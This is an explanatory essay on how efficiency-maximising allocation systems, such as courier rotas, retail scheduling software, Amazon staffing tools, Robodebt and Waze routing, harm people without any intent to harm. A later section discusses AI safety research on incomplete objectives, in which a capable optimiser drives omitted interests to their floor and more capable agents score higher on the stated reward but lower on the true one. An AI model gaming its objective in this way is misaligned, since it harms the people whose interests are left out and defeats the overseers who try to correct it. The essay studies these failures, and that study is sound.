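# Harms from efficiency-maximising allocation systems that arise without any intent to harm

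## How an allocation system reaches a decision

An allocation system is a procedure, usually software, that decides who receives a limited resource, task or service. Employers use such systems to assign shifts and deliveries, health services use them to allocate home care and donor organs, and ambulance services use them to choose where vehicles wait between calls. Most define efficiency narrowly and select the available plan with the lowest cost or the largest output. The gains can be considerable, but these systems can also harm people, sometimes badly, even though nobody who built or ran them intended it. How that happens depends on what the calculation includes and omits.

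The calculation is usually an optimisation model, which has four parts. The decision variables are the quantities that someone can choose. The objective function is the single quantity that the system tries to maximise or minimise. A constraint is a condition that every permitted solution must meet, even if meeting it worsens the result. The measured inputs are the numbers that the model takes as given. The simplest and oldest kind is the linear program, which *Introduction to Linear Programming* (2015), a set of university lecture slides, defines as a problem in finitely many variables with a linear objective function and a finite number of linear constraints. "Linear" means that effects stay in proportion, so twice the hours bring twice the output and twice the wages.

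### Three couriers

Suppose a delivery firm employs three couriers. In an hour A delivers 12 parcels, B delivers 10 and C delivers 6. Each earns 15 pounds an hour and may work up to 8 hours, and at least 160 parcels must go out. The firm wants the smallest possible wage bill. With a, b and c for the hours that the three of them work, the whole problem fits on three lines:

minimise 15a + 15b + 15c

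subject to 12a + 10b + 6c ≥ 160

and 0 ≤ a, b, c ≤ 8

The first line is the objective function, and the other two lines are the constraints. The hours are the decision variables, and the delivery rates and the wage are measured inputs.

A problem this small can be solved with common sense. Each parcel costs the firm 1.25 pounds in wages if A carries it, 1.50 if B does and 2.50 if C does. So the firm assigns parcels to A first, and A carries 96 in the full 8 hours. B carries the remaining 64 in 6.4 hours, and C gets none. The plan takes 14.4 hours of work and costs 216 pounds.

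If the requirement rises from 160 parcels to 161, B carries the extra parcel because A has no hours left. B works six minutes longer and earns another 1.50 pounds. This amount is the shadow price of the parcel requirement, which is the change in the best achievable total when the requirement goes up by one unit. It differs from the average cost of a parcel, 1.35 pounds, because it depends only on the courier who carries the extra parcel. It holds only within a range. Above 176 parcels, B has no hours left either, so C carries the rest and the shadow price rises to 2.50 pounds. Above 224 parcels, no permitted plan exists.

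*Duality in Linear Programming* (McCarl and Spreen, 2020) explains that every constraint has a price of this kind. A is limited to 8 hours. A ninth hour would cost 15 pounds but save the 18 pounds it costs B to deliver 12 parcels, so the limit has a shadow price of 3 pounds an hour. The limits on B and C have a shadow price of zero because neither courier reaches them.

These prices also prove that no cheaper plan exists. The wage bill can be rewritten as

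15a + 15b + 15c = 1.50 × (12a + 10b + 6c) − 3a + 6c

In any permitted plan, the first term on the right is at least 240 pounds, because at least 160 parcels go out. The second term subtracts at most 24 pounds, because A works at most 8 hours. The third term is never negative. Every permitted plan therefore costs at least 216 pounds, and the plan above costs exactly that. The third term also explains C's position, because each hour given to C adds 6 pounds to the total (C's reduced cost).

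C, the slowest, gets no hours at all, rather than just fewer than the others, because the saving is linear. Moving an hour's deliveries from C to B saves 6 pounds whether it is C's eighth hour or C's first, so the saving continues until C has no hours left. The result would be the same if the saving were only a penny.

### Where the method came from

Linear programming was developed separately in Soviet industry and in American military planning. In 1938 the laboratory of the Soviet Plywood Trust asked a Leningrad mathematician, Leonid Kantorovich, how to distribute raw materials to get the most out of its equipment. In his autobiographical note for the Nobel prize, *Leonid Vitaliyevich Kantorovich*, he described the start as "rather accidental". He soon found that problems in using farmland, cutting materials and routing transport had the same mathematical form.

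In *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production*, a 1939 booklet that reached English readers two decades later, Kantorovich (1960) works through an example with seven machines of three types, which make an item out of two parts. If each machine divides its day so as to make both parts in equal numbers, the shop turns out 77 complete items. If each type does mainly the work at which it is relatively best, the shop turns out 86, or about 11 per cent more. Kantorovich then adds a variant in which every process uses up a scarce resource. He uses electricity as the example, but remarks that the same symbol could stand for water or for the number of persons serving the process. Workers thus entered one of the first linear programs in the same place as electricity, without any ill intent, because labour was scarce and the algebra treats all scarce resources alike.

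During the Second World War, the Dutch economist Tjalling Koopmans worked on cargo routing in Washington as a statistician for the British Merchant Shipping Mission. He later attached a price to each location such that every shipping route in use makes exactly zero profit and every unused route makes zero or a loss (Scarf, 1995, *Tjalling Charles Koopmans*). The couriers fit the same rule. At 1.50 pounds a parcel, an hour of B's time brings in 15 pounds and costs 15, while an hour of C's brings in 9 and costs 15. (A's hour brings in 18, and the surplus of 3 is the price of A's limit.) When Kantorovich and Koopmans shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1975, Bentzel stressed in *Award ceremony speech* that such prices, a by-product of the calculation, are useful in practice because they let lower-level managers make decisions without loss of efficiency. The firm could tell a depot manager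 to accept any outside offer to carry a few parcels for less than 1.50 each, and the manager would not need to see the full plan.

When George Dantzig, mathematical adviser to the US Air Force's comptroller, set out in 1946 to mechanise the planning of deployment, training and supply, his first model had no objective function. Planners chose among the feasible programmes by "ad hoc ground rules issued by those in authority", as Dantzig recalls in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* (1981). They had little alternative, because there are more than 10^100 ways to assign 70 men to 70 jobs, and no planner could compare them. In *Linear Programming*, Dantzig gives this as the main reason nobody took much interest in optimising before 1947.

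By mid-1947 Dantzig had replaced the ground rules with an explicit objective, and that summer he proposed the simplex method for solving problems stated this way. The method moves from one extreme plan to the next, and at each one it uses the current shadow prices to test whether adding an unused activity would improve the total. Commercial use began in 1952 with petrol blending and soon overtook military use.

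The move from ground rules to an objective function also changed the kind of decision being made. An officer sets a ground rule for a recognisable kind of case and can be asked about it. Someone in authority still chooses the objective function, but does so once, in general terms, and usually before any particular person's case has come up.

### The steps around the calculation

The arithmetic is one stage in a longer process. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) calls this process the optimisation life cycle and divides it into modelling, measurement, computing (solving) and application. People make choices at every stage, and the people often differ from one stage to the next.

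The first step in the courier example is modelling, in which a manager chooses to minimise the wage bill rather than late deliveries or total mileage. Making hours the decision variable assumes that the firm sets them and the couriers accept them. As Laufer and colleagues observe, a model compares the options of a given decision-maker and leaves out who is in control and whether they should be. Some constraints record a physical fact or a budget, while others express a value, as the 8-hour limit or a fairness requirement might. A constraint that expresses a value rules out every plan that violates it, but gives no reason to prefer one remaining plan to another. The cheapest plan therefore tends to go right up to the limit, as it does with A's 8 hours.

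The model's form is also a choice. When Dantzig first presented linear programming to the Econometric Society, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that the world is non-linear. The mathematician John von Neumann replied on Dantzig's behalf that people should use the model if their application satisfies its axioms, and otherwise not. Dantzig later agreed that the world is non-linear, but he thought linear inequalities could approximate most of what planners meet. In the courier example, the axioms hold only if B delivers as many parcels in the seventh hour as in the first, and somebody has to judge whether that is close enough to true.

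The numbers in the plan come from measurement, which involves simplification. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a logistics company that plans its routes as if each truck's fuel efficiency were fixed, so it doesn't have to measure the effect of speed, traffic lights or fuel grade. A courier's "6 parcels an hour" is a similar simplification, and an analyst has to decide which weeks to average and whether to adjust for the district. These choices can change the plan. If C's measured rate were 9.9, the plan would stay the same, but at 10.1, C would get about 6.3 hours and B would get none.

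Errors in the inputs do not simply cancel out, either, because the solver selects whatever looks best in the data. Dantzig (1990) recounts in *The Diet Problem* how he tried to plan his own weight-loss diet on a computer in the early 1950s. The objective was to maximise the feeling of fullness, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. His data source listed vinegar as containing no water, so the optimal diet included 500 gallons of it. Laufer and colleagues report a similar problem in finance, where optimised portfolios put too much money into the assets whose returns analysts had estimated least accurately.

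The inputs are increasingly predictions. Machine-learning software fits a formula to past data and then applies it to new cases. A firm might give its model a forecast of C's speed tomorrow, based on the weather and the route, instead of last month's average. Fitting the formula is also an optimisation, because the software looks for the one with the smallest total error on past data. The allocation system then runs a second optimisation that treats the results of the first as fixed numbers, so a person's place in the plan may depend on a figure that no human wrote down. Laufer and colleagues cite a health-risk algorithm that scores about 200 million Americans a year to guide the distribution of health services. It was trained to predict each patient's future health costs.

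Solving a small linear program is a more or less neutral stage, but larger problems can take a long time to solve. The first large test of the simplex method was to find the cheapest adequate diet, a problem with 77 unknowns, and it took nine clerks with desk calculators about 120 working days in total. Engineers still simplify problems to save time. They often replace a hard problem with an easier one that permits more plans, which is known as relaxation, or accept an answer that is provably close to the best.

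Even the courier problem has room for choices here. Suppose that shifts come only in whole hours. The answer of 216 pounds then belongs to the relaxed problem, and the cheapest real rota costs 225. Four rotas cost exactly that:

| Hours for A | Hours for B | Hours for C | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 0 | 166 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 164 |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 162 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 160 |

The four allocations score equally on the objective function, but only two of them give C an hour. Whether C gets it therefore depends on how the solver happens to break ties, or on whether an engineer rounds 6.4 up to 7.

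Application is the stage at which somebody acts on the answer. That person assumes that the plan will have the effects the model predicts and that it will fit with other decisions, including tomorrow's run of the same model. They can also decline to use it. Dantzig's diet shows how much correction may happen at this stage. With vinegar off the list of foods, the computer prescribed 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water, spat it out, and asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor said most people had enough sense not to take too much, so Dantzig added an upper limit of three cubes. The model lacked a constraint that everyone had thought too obvious to write down, and he found the gap within a day because he was following the diet himself. Modellers don't usually follow their own plans. His colleague Ray Fulkerson had told him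 beforehand that they solved models to produce schedules "for others to follow, not for ourselves".

Fulkerson's remark describes most allocation systems quite well. Laufer and colleagues note that models pass between analysts, engineers and executives, although the mathematics may be written as if there were a single decision-maker. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, add that the people inside the process often set the objectives and constraints, while others affected by the result are outside it. An organisation may leave out even its own members' concerns. C works for the firm but had no part in the process, and has no hours. Nobody at the firm decided that C should have none. The manager was thinking about the wage bill, and the analyst about how to average a month of deliveries.

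## What it means to treat a person as an inefficiency

An allocation system treats a person as an inefficiency when it gives that person less, or nothing, because its objective function scores serving or using them as a loss. A courier can get no hours for this reason even when every figure in the system is correct. A courier whose name drops off the rota through a typing error also gets no hours, but the firm's objective did not produce that result.

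The loss has an exact size. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo call the method "pricing out an activity": take the activity's own entry in the objective function and subtract the shadow price times the amount of the resource involved. For an hour of C's time the entry is the wage of 15 pounds, and the hour delivers 6 parcels at a shadow price of 1.50 each. C's reduced cost is therefore

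15 − 6 × 1.50 = 6 pounds an hour

This number measures the rise in the wage bill. LINDO Systems' *Reduced Cost*, a help page for optimisation software, explains that it also measures how much an option must improve before it becomes worth using. C would have to accept 9 pounds an hour instead of 15, or deliver 10 parcels an hour instead of 6.

But the gap can close without any change in C. If 180 parcels must go out, 4 more than A and B can carry, C works 40 minutes. The shadow price is then 2.50 pounds, and C's reduced cost is 15 − 6 × 2.50, or zero. On a quiet day with 90 parcels, A carries everything and the shadow price drops to 1.25 pounds. C's reduced cost rises to 7.50 pounds, and B, who now has no work either, has a reduced cost of 2.50 pounds. Nobody's speed or pay has changed. The label depends on how a person's cost and output compare with other people's at a given level of demand,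 but a manager looking down a list of reduced costs could easily mistake it for a trait of the person.

Amazon's warehouses offer a rough real-world parallel. CBS News reported that the company used an automated system that tracked workers' productivity and could issue termination notices to people who missed their targets. Amazon said it was "absolutely not true" that the software alone was responsible for firing workers, since managers could intervene. A few years later, the company was afraid of running out of people to hire. Fortune (2022) reported that Michael Garrigan, who managed workers at its Phoenix warehouses until early 2022, recalled that Amazon had rolled back the policies he used to enforce and that it was "almost impossible to get fired as a worker". If this one former manager's account is right, output that could once have got a worker fired no longer did, because replacements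 had become scarce.

### Costly, spare or low-ranked

C is a costly unit of labour, since somebody else can deliver the same parcels for less. A person can also be an inefficiency by being spare capacity. Suppose all three couriers deliver 10 parcels an hour. The 160 parcels then take 16 hours, and the couriers have offered 24. No courier costs more than another, and everyone's reduced cost is zero. SAS, another maker of optimisation software, notes in its manual that a reduced cost of zero for an unused option indicates more than one best plan. A seventeenth hour would cost 15 pounds, with no parcels left to deliver. The plan therefore leaves out eight of the hours offered, and whose hours those are depends on how the solver breaks ties. The loss would come from paying for an unneeded hour, and the person who would have worked it may be as good as any colleague.

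People who need something from the system, such as home care or a donor organ, can be an inefficiency when they rank low among the claimants. For example, a rehabilitation programme might have one free place, which goes to the patient with the larger expected benefit. If patient P scores 5 points and patient Q scores 8, giving the place to P would lower the total by 3 points. This loss is like C's 6 pounds, but measured in benefit instead of wages. It also depends on circumstances, as C's does, because both patients would get in if there were two places.

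The cases differ in who gets what the loser goes without. P's place goes to Q, who is also ill. When C loses an hour, C loses 15 pounds, of which B earns 9 for carrying the parcels and the firm keeps 6. When an employer cuts an hour as spare capacity, the employer keeps the whole wage. "Somebody had to lose" is a much better defence in P's case than in the employer's.

### Shifts fitted to predicted demand

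Shop staff whose hours are set by scheduling software are often treated as spare capacity. Software automatically allocates the work schedules of one in four workers in the European Union, according to a European Commission survey cited in *Algorithmic management isn't the problem* (2025), a commentary from CEPS, a Brussels policy institute.

Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, describe how retailers schedule staff. The finance department takes a shop's sales or customer numbers from the same week of the previous year and adjusts them for business trends and the weather. A formula converts this forecast into labour hours. The software assigns those hours to full-time staff first and divides the rest among part-timers, who have usually said they are available for more hours than there are. Many of the algorithms were developed from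 methods for scheduling factory machines.

Williams and colleagues studied the scheduling system inside the clothing chain Gap, where only 5 per cent of shop-floor staff worked full time. About half of the part-timers wanted more hours, and 49 per cent held a second job. Store managers could edit the computer's schedule but were not supposed to exceed their allotted hours. If they did, an email to the whole district highlighted their store in red.

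Retailers generally defended unstable hours as unavoidable because customer numbers go up and down. The Gap study tested this with an experiment in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of the stores and kept 3 pilot stores in the treatment group, for a total of 19 treatment stores and 9 controls. All 28 had to publish schedules two weeks ahead and stop using on-call shifts, which a manager could cancel a few hours before they began. The treatment stores also tried to keep shift times the same from day to day and each person's shifts the same from week to week. Staff there could swap shifts through an app, and a core group had a loose promise of at least 20 hours a week. Thirteen of the treatment stores received some extra staffing, at a total cost of about $31,200.

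The scheduling software kept running unchanged, and managers made the changes largely by overriding it. The peer-reviewed analysis, *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), estimates that sales rose by 3.3 per cent while the use of labour fell by 1.8 per cent, which raised productivity by 5.1 per cent. The 2018 report had put the rise in median sales at 7 per cent. The unstable schedules had therefore been costing the stores money, although they were meant to save it.

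Changes in customer traffic accounted for only 30 per cent of the week-to-week variation in payroll hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters, which changed promotions and delivery dates after they had published the schedule. One manager expected a delivery of 250 boxes and received 11. Another used 70 hours of staff time preparing for a visit by senior executives who never came.

The other finding is that the software counted wages but not the sales lost when nobody on the floor knew where the stock was, or the hours managers spent repairing schedules. At one medium-sized store, the time needed to write the schedule fell from three or four hours to an hour and a half once shifts became regular. Experienced staff also became less likely to leave. The courier example also omits such costs. If each hour withheld from C cost the firm k pounds in recruiting and training replacements,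 C's true reduced cost would be 6 − k, and the cheapest plan would include C if k were above 6.

The omission could also go unnoticed. Williams and colleagues point out that thin, erratic staffing lowers sales, and that the next year's forecast starts from those lower sales. The forecast then calls for few staff hours, and the sales figures appear to confirm the forecast.

It is harder to say how much of the saving was an artefact of the accounting. The experiment tested several changes together, so their separate effects are unknown, and it involved one chain a decade ago, in stores whose managers had agreed to take part. The changes also did little about the shortage of hours. The average employee gained none, and in the weeks when the changes were in force, people worked about 20 minutes less than scheduled. The experiment gives good reason to think that much of the instability was needless,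 but much less reason to think that the stores should have employed people for more hours in total. A part-timer who wanted 30 hours and got 15 would have been only partly better off.

When the study ended, Gap cut the notice period for work schedules from two weeks to ten days, though it also began to offer extra hours to existing staff before hiring new people. HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* noted that the company had not committed to stable scheduling. Joan Williams, who led the research, said in an announcement by the funding programme Evidence for Action that employers may not know how much financial and health hardship unstable schedules cause. That is plausible for a head office that saw payroll every week but saw the shop floor only on arranged visits.

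### Amazon's staffing software in 2026

Amazon's managers have had the same conflict with software. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* summarises a 2026 Business Insider report that warehouse managers were repeatedly overriding a new AI system for allocating labour. Managers found loopholes that let them add staff hours, and some asked their superiors to switch the staffing controls off. They said the system pulled people away from areas that urgently needed them. They also said it took no account of what individual workers were good or bad at, a complaint Gap's managers had made about their own software ten years earlier.

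Amazon replied that the accounts reflected the limited experience of a few managers. It had also concluded that the recommendations could not bring the expected benefits if nobody followed them, and it plans stricter controls that will allow fewer manual overrides. The company has a point, because an organisation can't judge a plan it never carries out, and a manager responsible for one area has a motive to keep staff whom another area needs more. But Gap's managers used overrides to make their schedules more stable. If Amazon's managers have information the model lacks, stricter controls will stop them from acting on it and may make it harder for the company to discover what was missing.

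A separate Business Insider report described Full Facility Load Balancing, an Amazon tool that rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed stations to busier ones. *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), a summary in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, reports that internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and 193 million dollars a year. Amazon says that the figures are inaccurate and come from hypothetical models, and that managers remain in charge. The disputed figures imply a saving of about 28 dollars for each hour, which looks like the cost of employing somebody for that hour, with nothing subtracted for any effect on the people who change stations.

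Neither account shows that a worker lost pay or was hurt, and most of the complaints come from managers worried about output. But the accounts show a very large employer treating spare labour as something to find and remove within minutes, whereas the software at Gap worked on a scale of weeks.

### Discrimination and error

Critics often describe harms like these as discrimination, and sometimes they are right. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because they belong to a particular group, such as a race or a sex. C's treatment depends instead on C's output relative to B's. If C became slightly faster than B, the two would change places, but changing C's group without changing C's cost or output would leave the plan as it is. C would be no better off if all three couriers came from the same group.

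The two overlap when a neutral rule falls more heavily on one group without a good enough reason, which lawyers call indirect discrimination. C's 6 parcels an hour might reflect a disability. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* reports that scheduling based on predicted demand disproportionately affects women of colour in the United States. That is a serious objection to the practice, but it concerns who bears the burden. An employer could spread unstable hours evenly across every group and still cut just as many hours.

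Other harms come from plain error, and Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known example. From 2015 to 2019 the government used an automated process to look for overpaid social security benefits. The process took a person's annual income from tax records, averaged it across the year, and compared the average with what the person had reported while receiving payments. Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The average is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden that amount in every fortnight on benefits, and the government claims a debt. Peter Whiteford, a professor of public policy, told ANU Reporter that Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage part-time and casual work. Averaging therefore went wrong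 for people with the kind of irregular earnings that the law encouraged.

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. Some victims went without food, and some died by suicide. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants, bringing the scheme's total cost to the government to more than A$2.4 billion (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026).

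These people had a legal entitlement, and the system miscalculated it. If officials had used each person's actual fortnightly income, the false debts would have disappeared. No such correction helps C, whose figures are already right. A practical test is to apply the stated rule properly to the true figures and see whether the loss remains. If it does, the objection has to be to the rule.

Robodebt was only partly an error, though. Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues describe it in MIT Sloan Management Review as a system designed for efficiency. Before 2015, staff had investigated each mismatch between the two income records to find out whether there had been an overpayment. Under the new process, the government presumed there had been one, sent a demand, and left the recipient to prove otherwise, sometimes with records from seven years before. If nobody answered the letter, the case went to a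 debt collector. The averaging was an error, but the government had cut costs by removing the people most likely to catch it. In that sense it treated the checking as an inefficiency, and removing it harmed the recipients.

### If somebody must lose

The strongest defence of these systems is that someone loses under any rule. If the courier firm gives C an hour, B loses 36 minutes and 9 pounds, and B may need the money as much as C does. Seniority, a queue or a lottery would also disappoint someone. So the fact that a person did badly under a rule doesn't by itself show that the rule wronged them. This is correct, and it answers many complaints. If the rehabilitation programme has one place and will never have another, and the scores are accurate, P can object to the practice of ranking patients by benefit, but has little else to complain about.

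The defence depends on a real shortage, however, and people in different positions face different limits. A Gap store manager with a fixed budget of hours could not give everyone more work. The finance department that set the budget could have, by spending more money. When the limit is somebody's decision, the person who loses out has a complaint against whoever made it, and "there were no more hours" describes that decision but doesn't justify it.

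The cost of the alternative also matters. Dividing the courier work equally would take about 5 hours 43 minutes from each person and cost 257 pounds, against 216 for the cheapest plan. The firm might reasonably say that an extra 41 pounds a day is too much, but it would find that harder to say about the extra 6 pounds for giving C one hour a day, if that hour kept C in the job. Gap's stores saved nothing overall by making people's hours so erratic, so scarcity can't justify that part of the loss. Someone who loses out has a complaint when an available alternative would have spared them at a cost that is small compared with what they lost. Both figures can be calculated, but somebody has to judge what counts as small.

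A person who loses under the ranking may also object to losing repeatedly. Suppose that the rehabilitation programme has one place a month, and that a new patient who scores 8 points arrives each month. P, with 5 points, is still waiting. Two people now compete for every place, so one of them must go without, whatever the rule. Under the ranking, P goes without every time, for as long as such patients keep arriving. If the programme drew lots instead, P would have an even chance each month, and the probability of still waiting after four months would be one in sixteen. Someone would still be waiting at the end of every month, but not always the same person. Provided that waiting does not reduce anyone's benefit, the programme would produce 3 points less benefit in the month when P got in, and no less after that.

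## Harm from interests the objective leaves out

C's wages and P's expected benefit were at least included in the calculation. Many things that matter to people, here called omitted interests, appear in neither the objective function nor the constraints. A system can sacrifice these interests even though it has no information about them. If giving one up improves the total even slightly, the best plan gives it up, because the calculation includes the gain but not the loss.

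Suppose courier A's paid 8 hours have always included a half-hour rest, and the firm now lets its software set the length of the rest. Each minute cut from the rest lets A deliver another fifth of a parcel, which saves 30 pence of B's wages. The cheapest plan therefore has no rest and saves the firm 9 pounds a day. The software would remove the rest even to save a penny, because its model gives no value to A's rest.

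### The omitted-attributes theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how much damage an objective can do when it leaves out some of a person's interests. The person cares about L attributes of the world, at levels s(1) to s(L), and their true utility, U(s), rises with every attribute. Resources are limited by the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so once resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute k cannot fall below a floor, b(k).

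The person has to work through a machine, which is given an incomplete objective, Ũ. Ũ depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and increases with each of them. All three functions are continuous. While Ũ stays fixed, the machine changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, until Ũ approaches its maximum or grows without limit.

The first theorem concerns where the omitted attributes end up:

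if the world settles into a final state, then s(k) = b(k) for every omitted attribute k

If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, lowering it a little would free resources that could raise a counted attribute. The new state would be possible and would score higher on Ũ, so the machine would not have finished maximising Ũ.

A final state of this kind need not be bad, since the floors may be comfortable. The second theorem gives the condition under which low floors guarantee disaster:

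the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact for every number u

if and only if, for every u, every incomplete objective Ũ and every omitted attribute k,

there is a number B such that, whenever b(k) < B, optimising Ũ brings U down to u or below

"Compact" here means roughly that anyone who pushes the world far enough in any direction reaches a state that is either impossible or worse than u. The number u can be as terrible as one likes. If the condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the machine eventually brings the person down to that level, whichever attributes the objective counts and whatever method the machine uses. (If its progress is uneven, U may recover for a while, but it keeps falling back.)

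A small example shows what the condition rules out. Let x be the speed of deliveries and y the couriers' rest, with x + y ≤ 10, and let the objective count only x. If true utility is simply x + y, the machine can raise x by a thousand and lower y by a thousand, and utility stays at 10. No harm follows, because the exchange is equally good at every level. Now let each attribute matter less the more of it there is, for example with U = 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y). The condition then holds:

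| Speed, x | Rest, y | True utility, U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | −2 | −5.39 |
| 15 | −5 | −146 |

The machine's score improves in every row. True utility rises at first, because the couriers began with plenty of rest and little speed, but then it collapses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in their example of a content recommendation system. Its designers count advertising revenue and engagement quality, but not content diversity or community well-being. Utility ends below its starting level whichever two of these four attributes they count. An incomplete objective may therefore look successful in an early trial.

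The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made the basic point informally some years before. In a comment quoted in *Law Informs Code* (2022), he said that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is dangerous if people care about one of them. The theorem also specifies the direction in which the omitted attributes move and the condition under which the loss is unlimited.

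### How much of the theorem carries over

Real systems seldom meet all of these assumptions. First, they do not optimise without limit. A courier firm's software for setting hours and breaks cannot reduce a courier's rest indefinitely, because the courier would resign or collapse. The law may also set a minimum. If it requires a 20-minute break, the software can cut A's 30-minute break by only 10 minutes. It will cut all 10, though, so the legal minimum becomes the normal break.

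In the model, every attribute also competes for the same resources, but in practice some interests do not compete with the objective. Gap's more regular schedules benefited many of its staff and raised sales. An organisation that is wasting something can often improve its own results and other people's lives at the same time, at least until the waste is gone.

The argument behind the first theorem requires much weaker assumptions. If the system controls an interest that its objective omits, and can trade it for something the objective includes, the plan that scores highest on that objective will make the trade, even when a large loss brings only a small gain. This predicts the direction of the harm but not its size, which depends on how much the system controls and how far the omitted interest can fall.

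Some AI safety researchers take the argument further. They argue that a capable system can do great damage without malice if its objective leaves something out and it is able to find every exchange that raises its score. A's rest was safe while the software could set only hours, but disappeared once the software could also set breaks, even though the objective had not changed. *Law Informs Code* cites research in which more capable agents scored higher than less capable ones on the stated reward but lower on the true reward. Designers cannot simply write a complete objective. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares writing an objective to drafting a contract, and no contract covers everything the parties want.

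The main reply is that people watch the results and change the objective or switch the system off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this to their model by letting the person intervene at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, the most the person can guarantee is a gain of zero, by switching the machine off immediately. Otherwise the machine might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first check.

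The result is better if the machine wastes nothing, so that it lowers omitted attributes only as far as it must to raise counted ones, and if it works slowly compared with the checks. At each check the person works out how much utility another unit of each attribute would add, relative to the resources it would use. The objective then counts the J attributes with the highest figures. In the table, this means counting speed until the second row and then stopping, because speed and rest are now equally valuable. Each interval then brings an improvement. A machine that holds every omitted attribute constant is also safe, since any rise in its score is then a real gain. But its designers would have to protect a long list of things that, by assumption, nobody has written down. (A language model used as an allocator might recognise some of them unprompted, though it would not necessarily give them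 any weight.)

The reply therefore shows that an incomplete objective need not end in disaster, as long as the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react, they can still switch it off, and whoever can change the objective has a reason to. In the model, the last condition always holds because the same person sets the objective and suffers from its gaps. At the courier firm, the manager sets the objective but A gets tired, so the manager may have no reason to change it.

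### Costs that fall on other people

Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on third parties an externality. In the standard example, pollution, a factory's owner counts the price of coal but not the harm to the neighbours' health. Governments sometimes impose a tax equal to the outside cost so that the owner's calculation includes it, which economists call internalising the externality.

Nokhiz and colleagues apply the idea to optimisation. They propose listing everyone a plan affects, including people with no say in it, and asking what each wants. They then propose identifying the practice that left an interest out, adding the missing cost or benefit to the model, and deciding which level of the organisation should handle it. They describe three faulty practices, with an invented case for each.

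Ignorance means the optimiser lacks knowledge of the people or relationships involved. In the paper's example, a company assigns its employees to time slots at the office water cooler to minimise waiting. It overlooks the conversations people have there, and trust and the exchange of ideas suffer. Error means the optimiser relies on a false assumption. For example, a company assumes its past hiring decisions were unbiased and ranks job applicants with software trained on them. The paper compares this to Amazon's recruitment software, which was biased against women. The remaining practice is to put short-term interests first. For example, a company maximises quarterly sales through heavy discounting, and its customers learn to stockpile and wait for the next offer.

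The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Asking the employees would reveal what the water cooler was for, but consulting the sales department would not help if its pay depends on quarterly results. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that one case can fit several categories, depending on an organisation's priorities. Their list also doesn't obviously cover an organisation that knows about a harm but leaves it out because it falls on others, which may matter a lot for blame.

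The proposed remedy for the water cooler also shows how an interest can enter a model without counting for its own sake. The employees wanted each other's company. The revised objective rewards putting two employees in the same slot and penalises separating them, but the amounts depend on what their conversation is worth to their employer. If two friends' talk produced no useful ideas, there would be no reward for keeping them together, and the software could still separate them to save a few seconds of waiting.

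### Navigation apps and residential streets

Unlike employees, who can complain to their employer, people who live beside a short cut may have no relationship with the company that sends traffic past their homes. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) examines Leonia, a New Jersey town beside a bridge into New York City. The navigation app Waze looks for the fastest route for each user. As it became popular, it sent more drivers through Leonia when the highway was busy, and the town's streets filled up at rush hour.

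In the paper's model, the app sends drivers through Leonia whenever that is quicker than the highway. Crossing the town takes about 4 minutes. If the highway takes 4 minutes and 10 seconds, each driver saves 10 seconds by leaving it, and 300 drivers would save 50 minutes in total if traffic on the streets did not slow down. The app would send all 300, whatever the noise, danger and delay for residents, because none of that affects a user's travel time. The harm can be physical. Nokhiz and colleagues cite a 2018 Los Angeles Times column about cars spinning out and crashing on one of the city's steepest streets after apps directed drivers there.

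Much research on harmful algorithms looks for discrimination, usually by comparing how a system treats different groups of users. Kulynych and colleagues argue that such tests miss harm to people who don't use the system. Waze could offer equally good routes to drivers of every race and income and still fill Leonia with cars. The test would miss the harm to residents because its data would cover only drivers. They make the same point about home-rental platforms such as Airbnb, which might treat all guests fairly while pushing up rents for the neighbours.

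It also states the problem formally. A well-meaning company maximises its own gain together with its estimate of the benefit to society. If the estimate is wrong, society gets less than it could have had. For a broad class of cases, this shortfall grows roughly with the square of the error, so doubling the error makes the shortfall about four times as large. Slight mistakes in estimating what users want therefore do little harm, but leaving out everyone who lives in a town is a much larger error and can do much more.

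Kulynych and colleagues doubt that including the residents in Waze's estimate would solve the problem, because Waze may lack the money to model the peculiarities of every street and may be unable to control the combined effect of several competing apps. A company may also gain by leaving the residents to bear the harm. The researchers therefore look for "protective optimization technologies", which the affected people can use without the company's cooperation.

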